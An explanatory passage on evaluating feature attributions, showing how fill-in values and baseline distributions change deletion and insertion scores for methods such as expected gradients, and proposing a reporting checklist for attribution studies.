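Most comparisons on photographs use deletion and insertion tests, which have to replace pixels with some fill-in value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) examined how much this value matters by applying more than 15 attribution methods to the image classifier ResNet50 and computing deletion scores on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Their 11 fill-ins included black, the mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed a lot from one fill-in to another, so a researcher could choose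 a fill-in that favours a particular method.

The linear model $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, which outputs 7 for the input $(1, 4)$, shows how this happens. The deletion score is the average of two outputs, one after replacing the top feature and one after replacing both features, and a lower score is better.

| Attributions computed from | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Deletion score, filling with $(0,0)$ | Deletion score, filling with $(0,3)$ |
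|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline $(0,0)$ | 3 | 4 | **1.5** | 4.5 |
| Baselines with mean $(0,3)$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | **3.5** |

Each attribution gets its best deletion score when deleted features are filled in with its own baseline. In any linear model, replacing a feature with its fill-in value lowers the output by exactly the feature's integrated gradient from that fill-in, so no other attribution can score better. This is the concern about Kavak and Wachinger's noise baselines.

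Picard and colleagues prove that when the test sets the chosen features to zero, IG from a zero baseline is among the optimal methods. They also state that if the test instead adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to those features, the optimal methods rank by weight alone, as the plain gradient does. The proof of the noise result appears to have the order reversed. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the lowest deletion score comes from starting with the lowest weights. Their main point still holds, since the best order depends only on the weights under noise but also on the input when features are set to zero.

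Insertion tests start from an image made entirely of fill-in and restore the top pixels first. They gave more consistent rankings, but this was because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, as measured by the network's internal representations. Methods therefore score well largely by quickly restoring something the network recognises. With a combined score that subtracts deletion from insertion, like the DiffID score of Kim and colleagues, the ranking of 12 methods still depended on the fill-in.

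### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues think a good fill-in should remove a pixel's information and leave an image the network can process normally. None of the common fill-ins did both. Those that removed more information pushed the images further from the training data, and ResNet50 confidently assigned classes to several images made entirely of fill-in.

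Using an image generator to fill the deleted regions produces more realistic images, but it can restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test deletes part of the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. If the test deletes the dog, the generator may put snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". The deletion score then depends on the generator as well as on the attribution.

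One alternative is to search for an image that brings all the activations just before the network's final layer close to zero. This gave a better compromise between removing information and staying close to the training data. But the search isn't guaranteed to find the best image, and it must be repeated for each network. By the logic of the linear example, filling in with this image might also favour attributions whose baselines have a neutral output.

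Another reason not to treat these scores as the goal is that the best-scoring attribution may not show how much each feature contributed. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce rankings with the best possible insertion and deletion scores. That suits someone who wants a good removal order, but the training objective depends only on the order, so nothing makes the resulting values add up to a difference in output, as EG's do.

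Deletion tests are more convincing when they compare a ranking with a random one. Balfaqih and Arief replaced deleted features in two ways because 43 of their 47 features are either 0 or 1, so filling with the mean creates values that never occur. Replacing the top five SHAP features with their means changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for five random features. With values drawn at random from the training data, the changes were 19.3 and 5.9 points. The large gap under both methods is good evidence that the rankings find features the models use. The difference between two good baseline distributions will usually be much smaller, so a deletion test is a poor way to choose between them.

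### Rerunning with another defensible distribution

Convergence and deletion tests cannot show that an attribution answers the intended question. A practical check is to repeat the explanation with a second reasonable baseline distribution, such as patients from another year or a slightly wider age group. An obviously unsuitable distribution would only show that bad baselines give different results.

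In the lending example, switching the baselines from all applicants to approved applicants leaves both attributions negative, but debt's attribution is no longer twice as large as income's. A report should give both sets of attributions, both average outputs, and any changes in sign or in the leading features.

Some of the change may be noise. If the two runs use independent draws, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A change smaller than about twice this value could easily come from sampling.

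Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true explanation. This is right when the two distributions correspond to different questions, but stating the baseline isn't enough when both fit the same question. Suppose a doctor asks for a comparison with "similar patients", and two sensible definitions of similarity give opposite signs for blood pressure. Stating which definition was used doesn't help the doctor decide which result to act on. Either the question needs to be more precise, or the report should say that the answer depends on what "similar" means.

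Whoever picks the background sample can steer the result, so anyone who publishes an attribution must document how they drew it.

If EG disagrees with another method, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking the set-up before drawing conclusions. Both methods should explain the same output, use the same features and matching baselines, and treat absent features the same way. Each method's result should also be close to what it would give with a larger computing budget. Only then can the disagreement be attributed to the methods themselves. EG and random-baseline Shapley may still disagree after these checks because they treat the space between the baseline and the input differently.

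### What to report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they do not present as an established standard. The table adapts it to EG, with an invented hospital model as the example.

| Item | What to state for expected gradients | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Model version, training data, and the exact number explained | Version 3, log-odds of death within 30 days |
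| 2. Features and display | Any grouping, absolute values, clipping or smoothing | 40 clinical measurements, signed values |
| 3. Baseline distribution | Population, selection rule, number of stored items, average output | 1,000 random adults admitted in 2025; average −2.9 |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Whether baselines depend on the input or the model's output | Same baselines for every patient |
| 5. Path and sampling | Shape of the path, positions per baseline, any input noise | Straight line, one random position, no noise |
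| 6. Axioms | Which guarantees hold, and under what conditions | Complete on average; linear because the baselines are fixed |
| 7. Budget and uncertainty | Draws, seeds, standard errors, completeness gap | 2,000 draws, 10 seeds, largest standard error 0.02, gap 0.03 |
| 8. Sanity check | Effect of randomising the model's weights or the training labels | Rank correlation of 0.08 with a randomised network |
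| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Fill-in values, random-order control, agreement between runs | Two fill-ins; the same top five in 9 of 10 runs |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Problems that are likely in this setting | Correlated blood pressure readings; unrealistic points on some lines |

Much of this can be reported briefly. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* describes its EG baselines for photographs in one line, as 50 draws from a pool of 100 random ImageNet training images. From this, a reader can tell that more draws would reduce the sampling noise but would still compare each photograph with the same 100 images.

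Item 7 should cover the background sample as well as the draws from it. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples uses 1,000 reference samples and reports "exact computation; no sampling error". The calculation may be exact for those 1,000 records, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions.

A report on EG should include results from a second baseline distribution, which the checklist doesn't ask for. It should also include the background dataset, or at least a list of its record numbers. If medical or financial records have to stay private, the authors can publish the selection rule, the seed and summary statistics, and keep the exact records for an auditor.
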